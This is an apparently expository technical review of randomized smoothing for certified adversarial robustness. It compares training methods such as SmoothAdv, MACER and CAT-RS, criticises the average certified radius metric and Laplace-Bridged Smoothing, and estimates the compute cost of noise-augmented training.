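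*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) introduced SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. For each training image, SmoothAdv searches for the small change that most reduces the smoothed classifier's probability of the correct class. It then adds Gaussian noise to the altered image and trains on the result with the original label. The certificate still comes from the usual sampling procedure, so the guarantee is as rigorous as before.

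The strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier depends on whether it averages over noisy copies before or after taking the logarithm, which are the two sides of Jensen's inequality. Cohen and colleagues maximised the average cross-entropy over the copies, with little success. Salman and colleagues' attack, SmoothAdv, instead averages the probabilities first, which targets the smoothed classifier itself. With one noisy copy, SmoothAdv was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier, but it grew stronger as copies were added, up to about 128. Training against SmoothAdv also gave higher certified accuracy than training against attacks on the base classifier.

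On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 1.5, it rose from 29% to 38%, while smoothed accuracy fell from 57% to 55%. Pretraining on a lower-resolution version of ImageNet raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at small radii, from 73% to 80% at 0.25, but made no difference at 1.0.

SmoothAdv also reduced how often the certification procedure abstains. For the CIFAR-10 networks that were best at a radius of 2.0, which must use σ = 1.0, the abstention rate fell from 29.5% to 13.2%. But other published SmoothAdv networks at that noise level have a smoothed accuracy of about 45%, against 47% for Cohen and colleagues' network. If this SmoothAdv network is similarly accurate, the share of images certified as the wrong class rose from about 24% to about 42%.

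*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) takes a more direct approach by putting the radius itself into the loss. The certified radius depends on vote counts, which can't be differentiated, so MACER averages softmax probabilities over several noisy copies of each image and computes a radius from the averages. The loss has a term for the label and a penalty that grows as the radius falls short of a target. The target is necessary because the slope of Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as p_A approaches 1, which would make training unstable. The penalty applies only to images that the smoothed classifier already labels correctly.

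On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, MACER certified 43% of images at a radius of 1.0, the same as SmoothAdv and 6 points more than plain noise training. Its smoothed accuracy was 64%, compared with 54% for SmoothAdv and 57% for plain noise training. At a radius of 1.5, however, SmoothAdv certified 37% of images and MACER 31%. Zhai and colleagues trained MACER for 120 passes through the data, while the other two methods were trained for 90, so some of the difference may come from longer training.

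A third method penalises disagreement between noisy copies of the same image. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One measures how far the prediction on each noisy copy is from the average prediction over all of them, and the other pushes that average towards a confident answer. When the smoothed classifier is right, its certified radius is largest if the base classifier gives the same answer on every noisy copy. The ordinary loss is still needed because a network can give the same wrong answer on every copy.

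*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) introduces CAT-RS, a method that trains differently on each image depending on how well the network already handles it. CAT-RS runs the network on several noisy copies of the image and uses the share it labels correctly as an estimate of p_A. When the share is low, it trains only on the copies with the smallest losses, choosing how many at random around the number labelled correctly. Jeong, Kim and Shin argue that some noisy copies are unrecognisable, and that forcing the network to label them correctly makes it memorise noise. When the network labels every copy correctly, random noise rarely produces a difficult case, so the method searches near each noise pattern for the version that disturbs the prediction most, and trains on the worst one.

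Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared all these methods on CIFAR-10 in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. These are their results at σ = 0.5.

| Training method | Smoothed accuracy (r = 0) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
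| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |

Every later method certifies far more images than plain noise training at a radius of 1.0 but has lower smoothed accuracy. The curves cross at a radius of about 0.25, which corresponds to a p_A of 69% at this noise level.

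The exact figures depend on tuning. Zhai and colleagues list a SmoothAdv network at the same σ with 50% smoothed accuracy and 29% certified accuracy at radius 1.5. Its figures probably differ because it was trained against a stronger attack. Salman and colleagues found that allowing larger perturbations in the attack lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones.

Part of the reported progress over plain noise training came from comparing new methods with a baseline trained on fewer noisy copies of each image. Sun and colleagues gave plain noise training four noisy copies per step, as the newer methods already had. At σ = 0.25, it reached a smoothed accuracy of 81% and certified 50% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 77% and 42% in Cohen and colleagues' original results. Zhai and colleagues had found that MACER's smoothed accuracy at σ = 0.25 was 6 points above plain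 noise training, but in Sun and colleagues' comparison it was almost 3 points below.

### What the average certified radius hides

The last column of the table is the average certified radius, the measure that most of this research has tried to improve. It is the mean radius over the test set, counting any image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong as zero. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that modified the network or its training and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven based their claim on it alone, without an improvement at every radius.

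Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies of each image. The number of copies can also reverse a ranking. On a task with two equally common classes, they compare the constant classifier with one that has a p_A of 0.9 on every image. The constant classifier has the higher average with 50 copies, the lower one with 100, and the higher one again with 200. With ten classes and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier would reach only about 0.38 at σ = 1.0, below the 0.53 of plain noise training, so no published ranking is likely to have been distorted this badly.

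The more practical problem is that the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches one. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the average radius as raising it from zero to more than three quarters on another. An improvement that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing. After training, p_A is still below one half for 20% to 50% of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the noise level, and a researcher who optimises the average has no reason to work on them.

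Measurements of the trained networks match this account. The newer methods produce more images with a p_A near 1 than plain noise training does, and also more with a p_A near zero. Sun and colleagues compared the gradients, which determine how strongly an image changes the weights, for easy images (p_A above one half) and hard ones. The average gradient from an easy image was 0.45 times as large as that from a hard one under plain noise training, and 4.28 times as large under CAT-RS.

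To show that focusing on easy images was enough, they modified plain noise training in three ways. After a warm-up period they discarded the training images with low p_A, sampled the remaining images with larger radii more often, and searched for difficult noise patterns of the same length as the random ones. On CIFAR-10 this gave the highest average certified radius at all three noise levels, for example 0.760 at σ = 0.5, but smoothed accuracy at that level was 59.3%, more than 9 points below plain noise training. On ImageNet the method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best published method's gain in average radius over plain noise training.

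One of their own results complicates the criticism. At σ = 0.5, discarding the hard images without the other two changes left smoothed accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.4%, and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 23.7% to 29.0%. Much of the loss in smoothed accuracy came from the search for difficult noise. The result of discarding hard images fits the reasoning behind CAT-RS, that the network cannot learn to classify some images at a given noise level and that training on them is wasted effort. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding them lowered smoothed accuracy by almost 5 points.

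Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise levels, or the full distribution of p_A. By the first standard, newer training methods have made real progress. With the best σ chosen for each radius, CAT-RS beats plain noise training on CIFAR-10 by 68.1% to 66.7% at a radius of 0.25, by 58.8% to 50.0% at 0.5 and by 38.5% to 23.8% at 1.0. Plain noise training does better only at radius zero, by 81.3% to 76.3%. CAT-RS avoids this loss of accuracy on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, where it matches plain noise training's smoothed accuracy of 43.6% and certifies 26.8% of images at a radius of 2.0 instead of 19.4%.

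The choice of training method therefore depends on the consequences of errors. A classifier can do well on average and still misclassify every image in some group. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that consistently fails on certain faces.

### A noise level for each image

All these methods use one σ for every image, although the best σ varies a great deal between images. Choosing σ separately for each image would ease the trade-off, but the proof of the radius requires the same σ at x and x + δ. It compares the distribution of noisy copies of x with the same distribution shifted to x + δ. In high dimensions, the length of the noise is almost exactly σ√d, so if the perturbation changed σ even slightly, the two distributions would barely overlap, and the behavior of f on one would give almost no information about its behavior on the other.

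Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant in a neighbourhood of the image, even when it varies further away. They use randomized smoothing a second time to establish that σ is constant there.

1. A small network, smoothed with a fixed high noise level, chooses σ for the image from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certified radius is the distance within which that choice cannot change.
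2. The main classifier, smoothed with the chosen σ, labels the image and gives its own certified radius.
3. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the allowed error of 0.1% is split between the two certificates.

The small network is trained to choose the σ values that give larger radii, which are found by certifying each training image at every σ on the list with only 100 noisy copies. The consistency loss is added to keep these choices stable under noise. The main classifier is a denoiser followed by a large pretrained network, so its accuracy is not comparable with that of the noise-trained networks above. The whole procedure adds about 60% to the time needed to certify an image.

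The ImageNet experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image and compared the method with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that uses the largest σ at which it can certify the image.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
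| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing clearly beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 15.6% higher in relative terms at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% higher at 0.75. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, even though the classifier was fine-tuned for dual smoothing and not for the fixed levels. Dual smoothing's certified accuracy is at most 4.4 points lower at those radii, and it certifies 17% of images at a radius of 2.0, a radius that a fixed σ of 0.5 cannot reach. Dual smoothing is therefore useful to someone who needs one system for a wide range of radii, but a user with a single target radius would do better with a well-chosen fixed σ.

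The theorem allows a different classifier at each noise level, so the small network can also send each image to a specialist trained for the chosen σ. Sun, Mao and Vechev tried this on CIFAR-10 with one specialist for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0, and found that stronger specialists improved the combined system. Their strong specialist for large radii came from the study of average certified radius, whose authors had deliberately trained it to concentrate on easy images.

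## Is noise training always needed?

Noise training is not always needed. Smoothing leaves some simple classifiers unchanged, and in some artificial problems training on noisy data makes the smoothed classifier worse. But for image classifiers at the noise levels that give useful radii, noise training has given better results in every experiment that counts votes over real noisy copies. A 2026 paper reports excellent certificates without noise training, but those certificates do not apply to the smoothed classifier.

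### A classifier that smoothing leaves unchanged

Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change its predictions at any noise level. Such a classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary. Gaussian noise is as likely to push an input towards the boundary as away from it, so more than half of the noisy copies stay on the input's side and get the original label.

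The certified radius is also exact. If an input lies at distance D from the boundary, then p_A = Φ(D/σ), and the radius formula gives σ · Φ⁻¹(Φ(D/σ)) = D. For example, an input 0.3 from the boundary has a p_A of 88% at σ = 0.25 and 62% at σ = 1.0, but its radius is 0.3 in both cases. Smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy here, but it also has no benefit, because you can calculate D directly from the classifier's weights.

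The result does not extend to three classes. Suppose one class occupies a strip 0.5 wide between two others, and σ is 1.0. Only 20% of the noisy copies of an input at the centre of the strip stay inside it, and 40% land in each neighbouring class, so the smoothed classifier predicts one of the neighbours. The outcome depends on how large each class's region is compared with the noise, and on what lies next to it.

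### When training noise helps and when it hurts

Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, study this dependence with two separate noise levels. Training adds noise of strength α to the data, and smoothing adds noise of strength β at prediction time. The user needs a certain β to reach the required radius, and the problem is to find the best α for that β. They measure the result by the excess risk:

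Δ(α, β) = error rate after training with noise α and smoothing with noise β − error rate of the clean-trained classifier without smoothing.

Noise training is worth doing if some α above zero gives a smaller Δ than α = 0.

The analysis covers two classes, 0 and 1. The classifier returns 1 in separate regions of the input space and 0 everywhere else. Pal and Sulam call the distance between the regions labelled 1 the interference distance, and they prove one theorem for each extreme of this distance.

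Noise training only does harm in some problems where the regions are further apart than the reach of both the training noise and the smoothing noise. The proof uses spherical regions and noise drawn uniformly from a ball. Training on noisy data shrinks each sphere, because noisy inputs near its edge come mostly from outside, and smoothing then shrinks it again. Without training noise, each sphere shrinks only once, so the smoothed classifier makes fewer errors.

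Noise training can help when the regions are close together. Noisy samples from neighbouring regions overlap in the gap, so a noise-trained classifier also labels the gap 1. The merged region is large enough to survive smoothing, even though each region alone is too small.

### Two intervals on a line

Both effects appear when the input is a single number. As an example with regions that are far apart, suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Inputs between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4 have label 1 with probability 0.75, and all others have label 0. The best classifier returns 1 on the two intervals and 0 elsewhere. It is wrong on a quarter of the inputs in those intervals, or 10% of all inputs.

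If the noise is uniform and moves an input by up to 0.2 in either direction, smoothing the clean-trained classifier does not change its predictions. Even an input just inside an interval has slightly more than half of its noisy copies inside that interval. The error rate therefore stays at 10%.

Now suppose the classifier is trained on noisy inputs. A noisy input at 1.03 could have come from anywhere between 0.83 and 1.23. Only 57.5% of that range lies in the interval, where three quarters of the inputs have label 1, so the probability of label 1 is 43% and the best answer is 0. By the same calculation, noise training moves every edge inwards by 0.067, and smoothing leaves the edges in their new positions. The strips between the old and new edges hold 5.3% of the inputs. The classifier is now wrong for three quarters of these instead of one quarter, which raises the total error rate to 12.7%.

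Noise training made the classifier more accurate on individual noisy inputs, as intended. But it was unnecessary, because the vote over many noisy copies already corrects errors near the decision boundaries.

Pal and Sulam give an example of regions that are close together, with inputs spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. Inputs in a gap of width 0.04 in the middle have label 0, and the rest have label 1. The classifier also returns 0 for inputs below −0.25 or above 0.25. The smoothing noise is uniform with a total width of 0.93.

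- **Without training noise.** The two intervals labelled 1 have a combined width of 0.46, which is less than half of 0.93. No input can get a majority for 1, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 everywhere and is wrong for 92% of inputs.
- **With training noise of total width 0.1.** A noisy input at the centre of the gap comes from a range of width 0.1, and 0.06 of that range has label 1. The trained classifier therefore returns 1 in the gap too. The merged region is 0.5 wide, more than half of 0.93, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 for every input and is wrong only for the 8% in the gap.

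If the gap is wider than 0.05, this training noise no longer closes it, and the smoothed classifier again returns 0 everywhere. Stronger training noise would still work for gaps up to 0.23, the width of each interval. Whether the regions count as close therefore depends on the noise, their size, and the distance between them.

The example proves that noise training can help, but in a limited way. Each smoothed classifier gives a single answer for all inputs, and noise training only switches that answer from the rarer label to the more common one.

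### How much of this applies to images

Pal and Sulam first tested the theory on artificial data, with discs of radius 10 placed at random in a square 100 units wide. When the discs were at least 3 units apart, noise training never reduced the error rate. When they were closer together, noise training reduced the error rate once the smoothing noise was strong enough.

They then trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using many values of α between 0 and 1. They smoothed each network at a range of values of β, with 100 noisy copies per image for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the best α was above zero for every β. They conclude that real images probably have a small interference distance.

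That conclusion is indirect, because nobody has measured the interference distance of an image dataset, and Pal and Sulam say it is unclear how to do so efficiently. But it is consistent with the distances involved, since at σ = 0.5 the noise moves an ImageNet photograph further than its distance to an unrelated photograph. The theorem showing that noise training does harm requires the regions to be further apart than the noise reaches, so it cannot apply there.

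The theory also omits what is probably the main reason image classifiers need noise training. It assumes ideal learning, in which clean training gives the right answer for every input, even those far from any training image. In practice, training on clean photographs does not determine a network's answers that far away. Pal and Sulam extend the theorem about harm to imperfect learning, but only if the predicted probability differs from its ideal value by less than 0.5 for every input. A network that confidently labels a noisy image of a cat "frog" does not meet that condition.

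Their formula for the noise-trained classifier also contains an error. To find the probability of label 1 for a noisy input, it averages over all the clean inputs that could have produced it, weighted by the noise distribution alone. The correct average also weights each clean input by how common it is. The two averages agree where inputs are spread evenly over the width of the noise, as in the first example above and most of the second. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the difference matters for them. The formula mixes the labels of any photographs within reach of the noise, but an ideal classifier could still tell them apart, because a noisy copy remains closer to its own original than to other photographs.

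Pal and Sulam also prove an upper bound on the excess risk for any two-class problem, which increases with both α and β. A rising upper bound does not mean that the risk itself rises, so this result does not show that α = 0 is the safest choice. The bound is also uninformative for large images. An input counts as safe only if everything within the typical length of the smoothing noise has the same label. At σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, photographs of other classes lie well within that distance, so no photograph counts as safe and the theorem guarantees only that the excess risk is at most 100%.

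Finally, the theory and experiments concern smoothed accuracy without an adversary. Low error at radius zero is necessary but not sufficient for high certified accuracy.

### Should the training noise match the smoothing noise?

Cohen and colleagues fixed the smoothing noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the training noise to test the usual practice of matching the two. Certified accuracy was highest when they matched, and training with too little noise seemed to do more damage than training with too much. A plausible reason is that a network trained with too little noise, or in the extreme case on clean images, must classify images unlike any it has seen. A network trained with too much noise has learned to ignore some useful detail but can still handle the smoothing noise.

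In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Pal and Sulam found that the best α generally differed from β, and they suggest choosing the two separately. They note that the SmoothAdv and MACER papers reported similar observations.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cohen and colleagues measured certified accuracy over a range of radii, while Pal and Sulam measured only smoothed accuracy. Matched noise trains the network on the kind of input it will receive, so it suits the goal of classifying as many individual noisy copies correctly as possible. Smoothed accuracy instead depends on getting more than half of the copies right for as many images as possible. In the example with distant intervals, matched noise gave the best classifier for single noisy inputs, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of a classifier trained without noise.

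The evidence for a mismatch is also weaker than it looks. Pal and Sulam compared many closely spaced values of α, so even if α = β were best, chance would usually put the lowest measured error at another value. They used 4,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gives an accuracy of about 65% a standard error of roughly 0.75 percentage points. They also chose the best α using the same test images, which exaggerates its advantage.

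Training with the same noise level σ used for smoothing is therefore a sensible default, especially when large radii matter. Someone who cares mainly about smoothed accuracy could try training levels near σ and compare them on separate validation images. Each extra level requires another training run, which takes little compute for a small network but a lot for a large one.

### Smoothing a model that predicts movement

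Results outside image classification are more mixed. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, smoothed two models that predict a vehicle's future path from its recent one. Because the output is a path, not a class, they averaged the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the input instead of taking a vote. They added noise either to the recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration. With control noise, they recalculated the positions from the noisy controls, which is less likely to produce physically impossible movements such as very sharp turns.

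One experiment on rounD, a set of recordings from German roundabouts, compared smoothing an ordinary model only at prediction time with also training the model on noisy paths. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths, with noise of 0.25 m. The attack changes the vehicle's observed path by up to 1 m.

| Model and noise type | No attack, ordinary training | No attack, noise training | Attack, ordinary training | Attack, noise training |
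|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, position noise | 0.34 | 0.30 | 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Trajectron++, control noise | 0.53 | 0.38 | 4.88 | 1.10 |
| ADAPT, position noise | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.64 | 1.21 |
| ADAPT, control noise | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Without smoothing, Trajectron++ had an error of 0.12 m with no attack and 6.3 m under attack. Noise training improved its smoothed predictions under attack for both types of noise and at all three noise levels tested. With control noise of 1 m, it cut the error under the same attack from 10.1 m to 0.9 m.

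ADAPT is more robust before smoothing, with errors of 0.54 m and 0.75 m. It did best with control noise and ordinary training, which beat the unsmoothed model even without an attack. Noise training made predictions under control noise worse at every noise level. It improved predictions under position noise, but they were still worse than the unsmoothed model's.

This fits the explanation for the failure of image classifiers. A recent path is a short list of numbers, and with mild control noise it still looks like a path that a real vehicle could take. ADAPT apparently handles such paths without retraining, and noise training then only makes its task harder. The same noise clearly disturbs Trajectron++, so whether noise training is needed depends on the model as well as the data.

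Schumann and colleagues' comparison covers one dataset and one attack method. They measured errors under that attack but did not calculate certified guarantees, so their results do not show whether ordinary training is enough for useful certificates.

### Does Laplace-Bridged Smoothing remove the need?

Lin and colleagues present Laplace-Bridged Smoothing as a way to certify an image classifier without noise training. The method runs the network once on the clean image and replaces the votes over noisy copies with a calculation.

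1. **Linearise.** The method approximates all the layers except the last by a linear function around the clean image, using the derivatives of the network there.
2. **Approximate the logits as Gaussian.** If the network were linear, Gaussian noise in the image would produce Gaussian noise in the logits (the raw class scores), centred on the logits of the clean image. The method also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
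3. **Replace the Gaussian by a Dirichlet distribution.** A Dirichlet distribution generates random lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A formula called the Laplace bridge chooses its parameters to imitate the Gaussian logits after the softmax step.
4. **Sample.** The method draws 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and counts how often the top class has the largest probability. It then calculates a lower bound with the Clopper–Pearson interval and puts that bound into the usual radius formula.

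On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, Lin and colleagues report the following results for a 110-layer network trained on clean images.

| Radius | Vote over real noisy copies | Laplace-Bridged Smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% | 85.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.8% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 81.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.0% | 75.2% |

A ViT-B/16 on ImageNet has a smoothed accuracy of 0.4% with the majority vote and 67.0% with the new method. The new method is also faster, taking 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8.

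The two columns cannot describe the same smoothed classifier. The theorem behind the radius applies to the classifier that returns the class with the most actual votes. With 100,000 copies, the standard procedure almost always certifies the right class if its true share of the votes is above about 51%, but it did so for only 8.4% of the images. The new method certifies a radius of 1.0 for 75.2% of the images, which requires a share of at least 97.7%. For about two thirds of the images, it therefore assigns at least 97.7% of the votes to a class that actually receives about half of them or fewer.

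The Clopper–Pearson interval accounts for the randomness of drawing 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for any difference between that distribution and the network's real answers. Drawing more lists narrows the interval but doesn't reduce this approximation error.

Lin and colleagues prove a result about accuracy, but only for step 3. They bound the difference between the Gaussian and Dirichlet versions when the logits vary little, up to a constant they do not calculate. Step 1 likewise assumes the noise is small. At σ = 0.5, the noise moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 28 in L2 distance, and the collapse of the real vote shows that the network does not behave there as it does near the clean image.

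The Dirichlet step can also be badly overconfident when the variation is large. With K classes, average logits μ and variances v, the parameter for class k is

a_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) · Σ_j e^(−μ_j)).

Suppose there are ten classes and the correct logit is 9 higher than the others on average, but noise gives each logit an independent standard deviation of 5. The correct class then has the highest logit about 61% of the time, which would give a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.5. The formula, however, gives the correct class a Dirichlet parameter of about 29 and each other class about 0.04, so the correct class has the largest probability in practically every Dirichlet sample and the radius reaches the sampling ceiling of about 1.9. The exponential of the average logit outweighs the variance, so a network that is confident on the clean image gets a large radius even if noise often changes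 its answer.

The theorem also does not justify applying the certificate to a different classifier, the one that returns the method's own top class. It compares the votes of one fixed classifier on two overlapping clouds of noisy copies, whereas the method builds a new approximation around each image. Because the approximation centres on the clean logits, its top class is usually the network's ordinary answer on the clean image. If the certificates applied to that answer, an ordinary network would have no adversarial example within a radius of 1.0 for three quarters of CIFAR-10 images, contrary to long experience of attacks on such networks. Lin and colleagues did not attack their certified images, which would have tested this directly.

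The high numbers come from replacing the network with a linear approximation around each image. This removes the effect of noise that makes noise training necessary, and leaves an estimate of the distance to the decision boundary based on the network's slope at that image. The estimate may help rank images by fragility, but it guarantees nothing about the network itself.

The effect of noise training also suggests that the method does not measure the real vote. Noise training greatly raises the real vote's smoothed accuracy, so a method that measured that vote would have improved greatly. Lin and colleagues instead found that noise training slightly lowers their method's certified accuracy. They attribute this to less separated logits, which make the approximation more cautious.

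A valid version would need a proven limit on the total approximation error, and would subtract it from the bound on p_A before calculating the radius. If the bound were 0.99 and the error at most 0.1, the radius at σ = 0.5 would fall from 1.16 to 0.61. Proving such a limit would require analysing how the network behaves across the whole distribution of noisy copies, and randomized smoothing became popular because it avoids that analysis.

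## What does it cost to retrain a large model on noisy images?

Noise-augmented training costs about as much as ordinary training of the same network, because adding random numbers to an image takes almost no computation compared with running the network on it. Retraining a mid-sized network such as ResNet-50 can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Training a large pretrained model may have cost several hundred times as much, and training a version on noise from the start would cost that amount again.

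### A measured case

Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet ResNet-50 in about three days on four NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti cards, or about 12 GPU-days. The noise level changes only the size of the random numbers added to the images, so training networks for all three noise levels presumably took about 36 GPU-days.

Other teams measured similar times. Zhai and colleagues ran the same training code on four P100 processors in 54 hours, or 9 GPU-days. Salman and colleagues used four V100 processors and report two to six days, depending on the training method. Plain noise training needs the least computation of the methods they ran, so it probably took about two days, or 8 GPU-days.

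At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, retraining the model at one noise level costs between $380 and $580. Prices vary by processor and provider, but using one price makes the estimates in this section easier to compare.

### A simple cost model

Four factors determine most of the training bill:

total cost = B × L × P × S

- **B** is the cost of training the network once in the ordinary way.
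- **L** is the number of noise levels, if each one needs its own network.
- **P** is the cost of one pass through the training set, relative to ordinary training.
- **S** is the length of the training schedule, relative to ordinary training.

For plain noise training, P and S are both about 1. Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati write in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* that Gaussian noise adds "little to no training overhead". The total for three noise levels is therefore about 3B. More elaborate training methods raise P, and some also raise S.

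In ordinary training, the computer does two things with each image. A forward pass runs the network and computes the loss, and a backward pass works out how each weight affects the loss. Counting these forward–backward pairs gives a good prediction of P:

- Plain noise training needs one pair per image.
- MACER, which puts the certified radius into the loss, needs one pair for each of its k noisy copies. Zhai and colleagues used k = 2 on ImageNet and k = 16 on CIFAR-10.
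- SmoothAdv, which trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, needs (T + 1) × m pairs. Each of the T steps of the attack runs the network on m noisy copies, and the weight update then runs it on m more.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues trained SmoothAdv with one noisy copy of each image and an attack of one or two steps, which takes two or three pairs of forward and backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, they used up to eight copies and ten steps, which takes up to 88 pairs.

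Zhai and colleagues timed all three methods at σ = 0.25, running each dataset's experiments on the same machine. The table compares their measurements with the predicted number of pairs.

| Dataset and method | Pairs per image | Measured P | Passes through the data | Total GPU-days | Certified accuracy at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, plain noise | 1 | 1.0 | 90 | 9.0 | 49% |
| ImageNet, MACER | 2 | 1.6 | 120 | 19.7 | 57% |
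| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 2 or 3 | 3.6 | 90 | 32.2 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, plain noise | 1 | 1.0 | 150 | 0.05 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 16 | 16.1 | 440 | 2.6 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 3 to 88 | 63.4 | 150 | 3.5 | 57% |

MACER on ImageNet takes less than twice as long per epoch as plain noise training, probably because each image is loaded and cropped only once, however many noisy copies are made. SmoothAdv takes slightly longer than its three pairs of forward and backward passes alone would, because the attack requires some additional computation.

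MACER's long schedule adds about as much to its training time as its extra noisy copies of each image do. On ImageNet, MACER makes a third more passes through the data than plain noise training, which raises its training time from 1.6 to 2.2 times as long. When Zhai and colleagues cut its CIFAR-10 schedule from 440 passes to 150, its results were still comparable to SmoothAdv's, and it trained four times faster.

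The consistency method penalises differences between a model's predictions on noisy copies of the same image. It needs only two copies per image, so it should take about twice as much compute as plain noise training. Sun and colleagues chose it for their dual smoothing system because it was the fastest of the improved methods and still competitive.

The cost model leaves out the search for good settings. Salman and colleagues certified 24 SmoothAdv networks on ImageNet, covering three noise levels, four attack sizes and two kinds of attack. If each took the full six days on four V100s, training all 24 took 576 GPU-days, or about $28,000. On CIFAR-10 they released hundreds of networks. Published training times usually cover one successful run, so they understate what a team spends if it starts without known settings.

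### Copying robustness from a network that already has it

The extra cost of methods like SmoothAdv recurs every time a developer changes the architecture. Vaishnavi and colleagues try to pay it only once. Their method, certified robustness transfer, starts with a "teacher" network that a slow method has already made robust, and trains a new "student" network to imitate it:

1. Add Gaussian noise to a batch of training images.
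2. Run both networks on the same noisy images.
3. Measure the distance between the two lists of class probabilities.
4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce that distance.

If the teacher gives the correct class a high probability on most noisy copies of an image, a student that matches the teacher will too. Training the student requires no adversarial attack and only one noisy copy per image, so the only addition to plain noise training is a forward pass through the teacher.

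Vaishnavi and colleagues compared this with SmoothMix, which trains on blends of images and their adversarial versions and takes about five times as long as ordinary training. They used CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.25 and one Titan V GPU.

| Network | SmoothMix | Transfer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt29 | 45.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 9.4 |
| DLA | 35.6 hours | 3.5 hours | 10.3 |
| RegNetX | 15.4 hours | 3.4 hours | 4.5 |

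The average speed-up is 8.06 times, and total training time for the three networks falls from 96.2 to 11.7 hours. The students were also slightly more robust than the same architectures trained with SmoothMix. For example, the ResNeXt29 student had a certified accuracy of 58.3% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 53.8% for SmoothMix.

The saving leaves out the 19 hours spent training the teacher. Including them brings the total for transfer to 30.7 hours and cuts the saving to 68%. Vaishnavi and colleagues argue that the teacher's training time becomes negligible if the teacher is used to train many later networks. In support, they trained a chain of three networks, each imitating the one before, and found no loss of robustness along the chain. A developer without a teacher can train a small one first. Training a 20-layer teacher and then a 110-layer student took 10.1 hours, against 19.0 for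 training the 110-layer network directly, and gave a slightly lower average certified radius (0.540 against 0.550).

The comparison with SmoothMix also makes the method look better than it is. Transfer gives the benefit of a compute-heavy loss, but it takes slightly more compute than plain noise training, so it cannot reduce the compute needed for retraining below B.

The ImageNet results are weaker. A ResNet-50 student only matched its ResNet-18 teacher. At σ = 0.5, the student of a SmoothAdv teacher had an average certified radius of 0.684, compared with 0.820 for a ResNet-50 trained directly with SmoothAdv. Students of MACER and SmoothMix teachers reached 0.576 and 0.661. All three are below the 0.720 that Zhai and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 with plain noise training. That comparison is rough because the two teams got different results for MACER, with Zhai and colleagues' network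 scoring 0.831 and Vaishnavi and colleagues' scoring 0.653.

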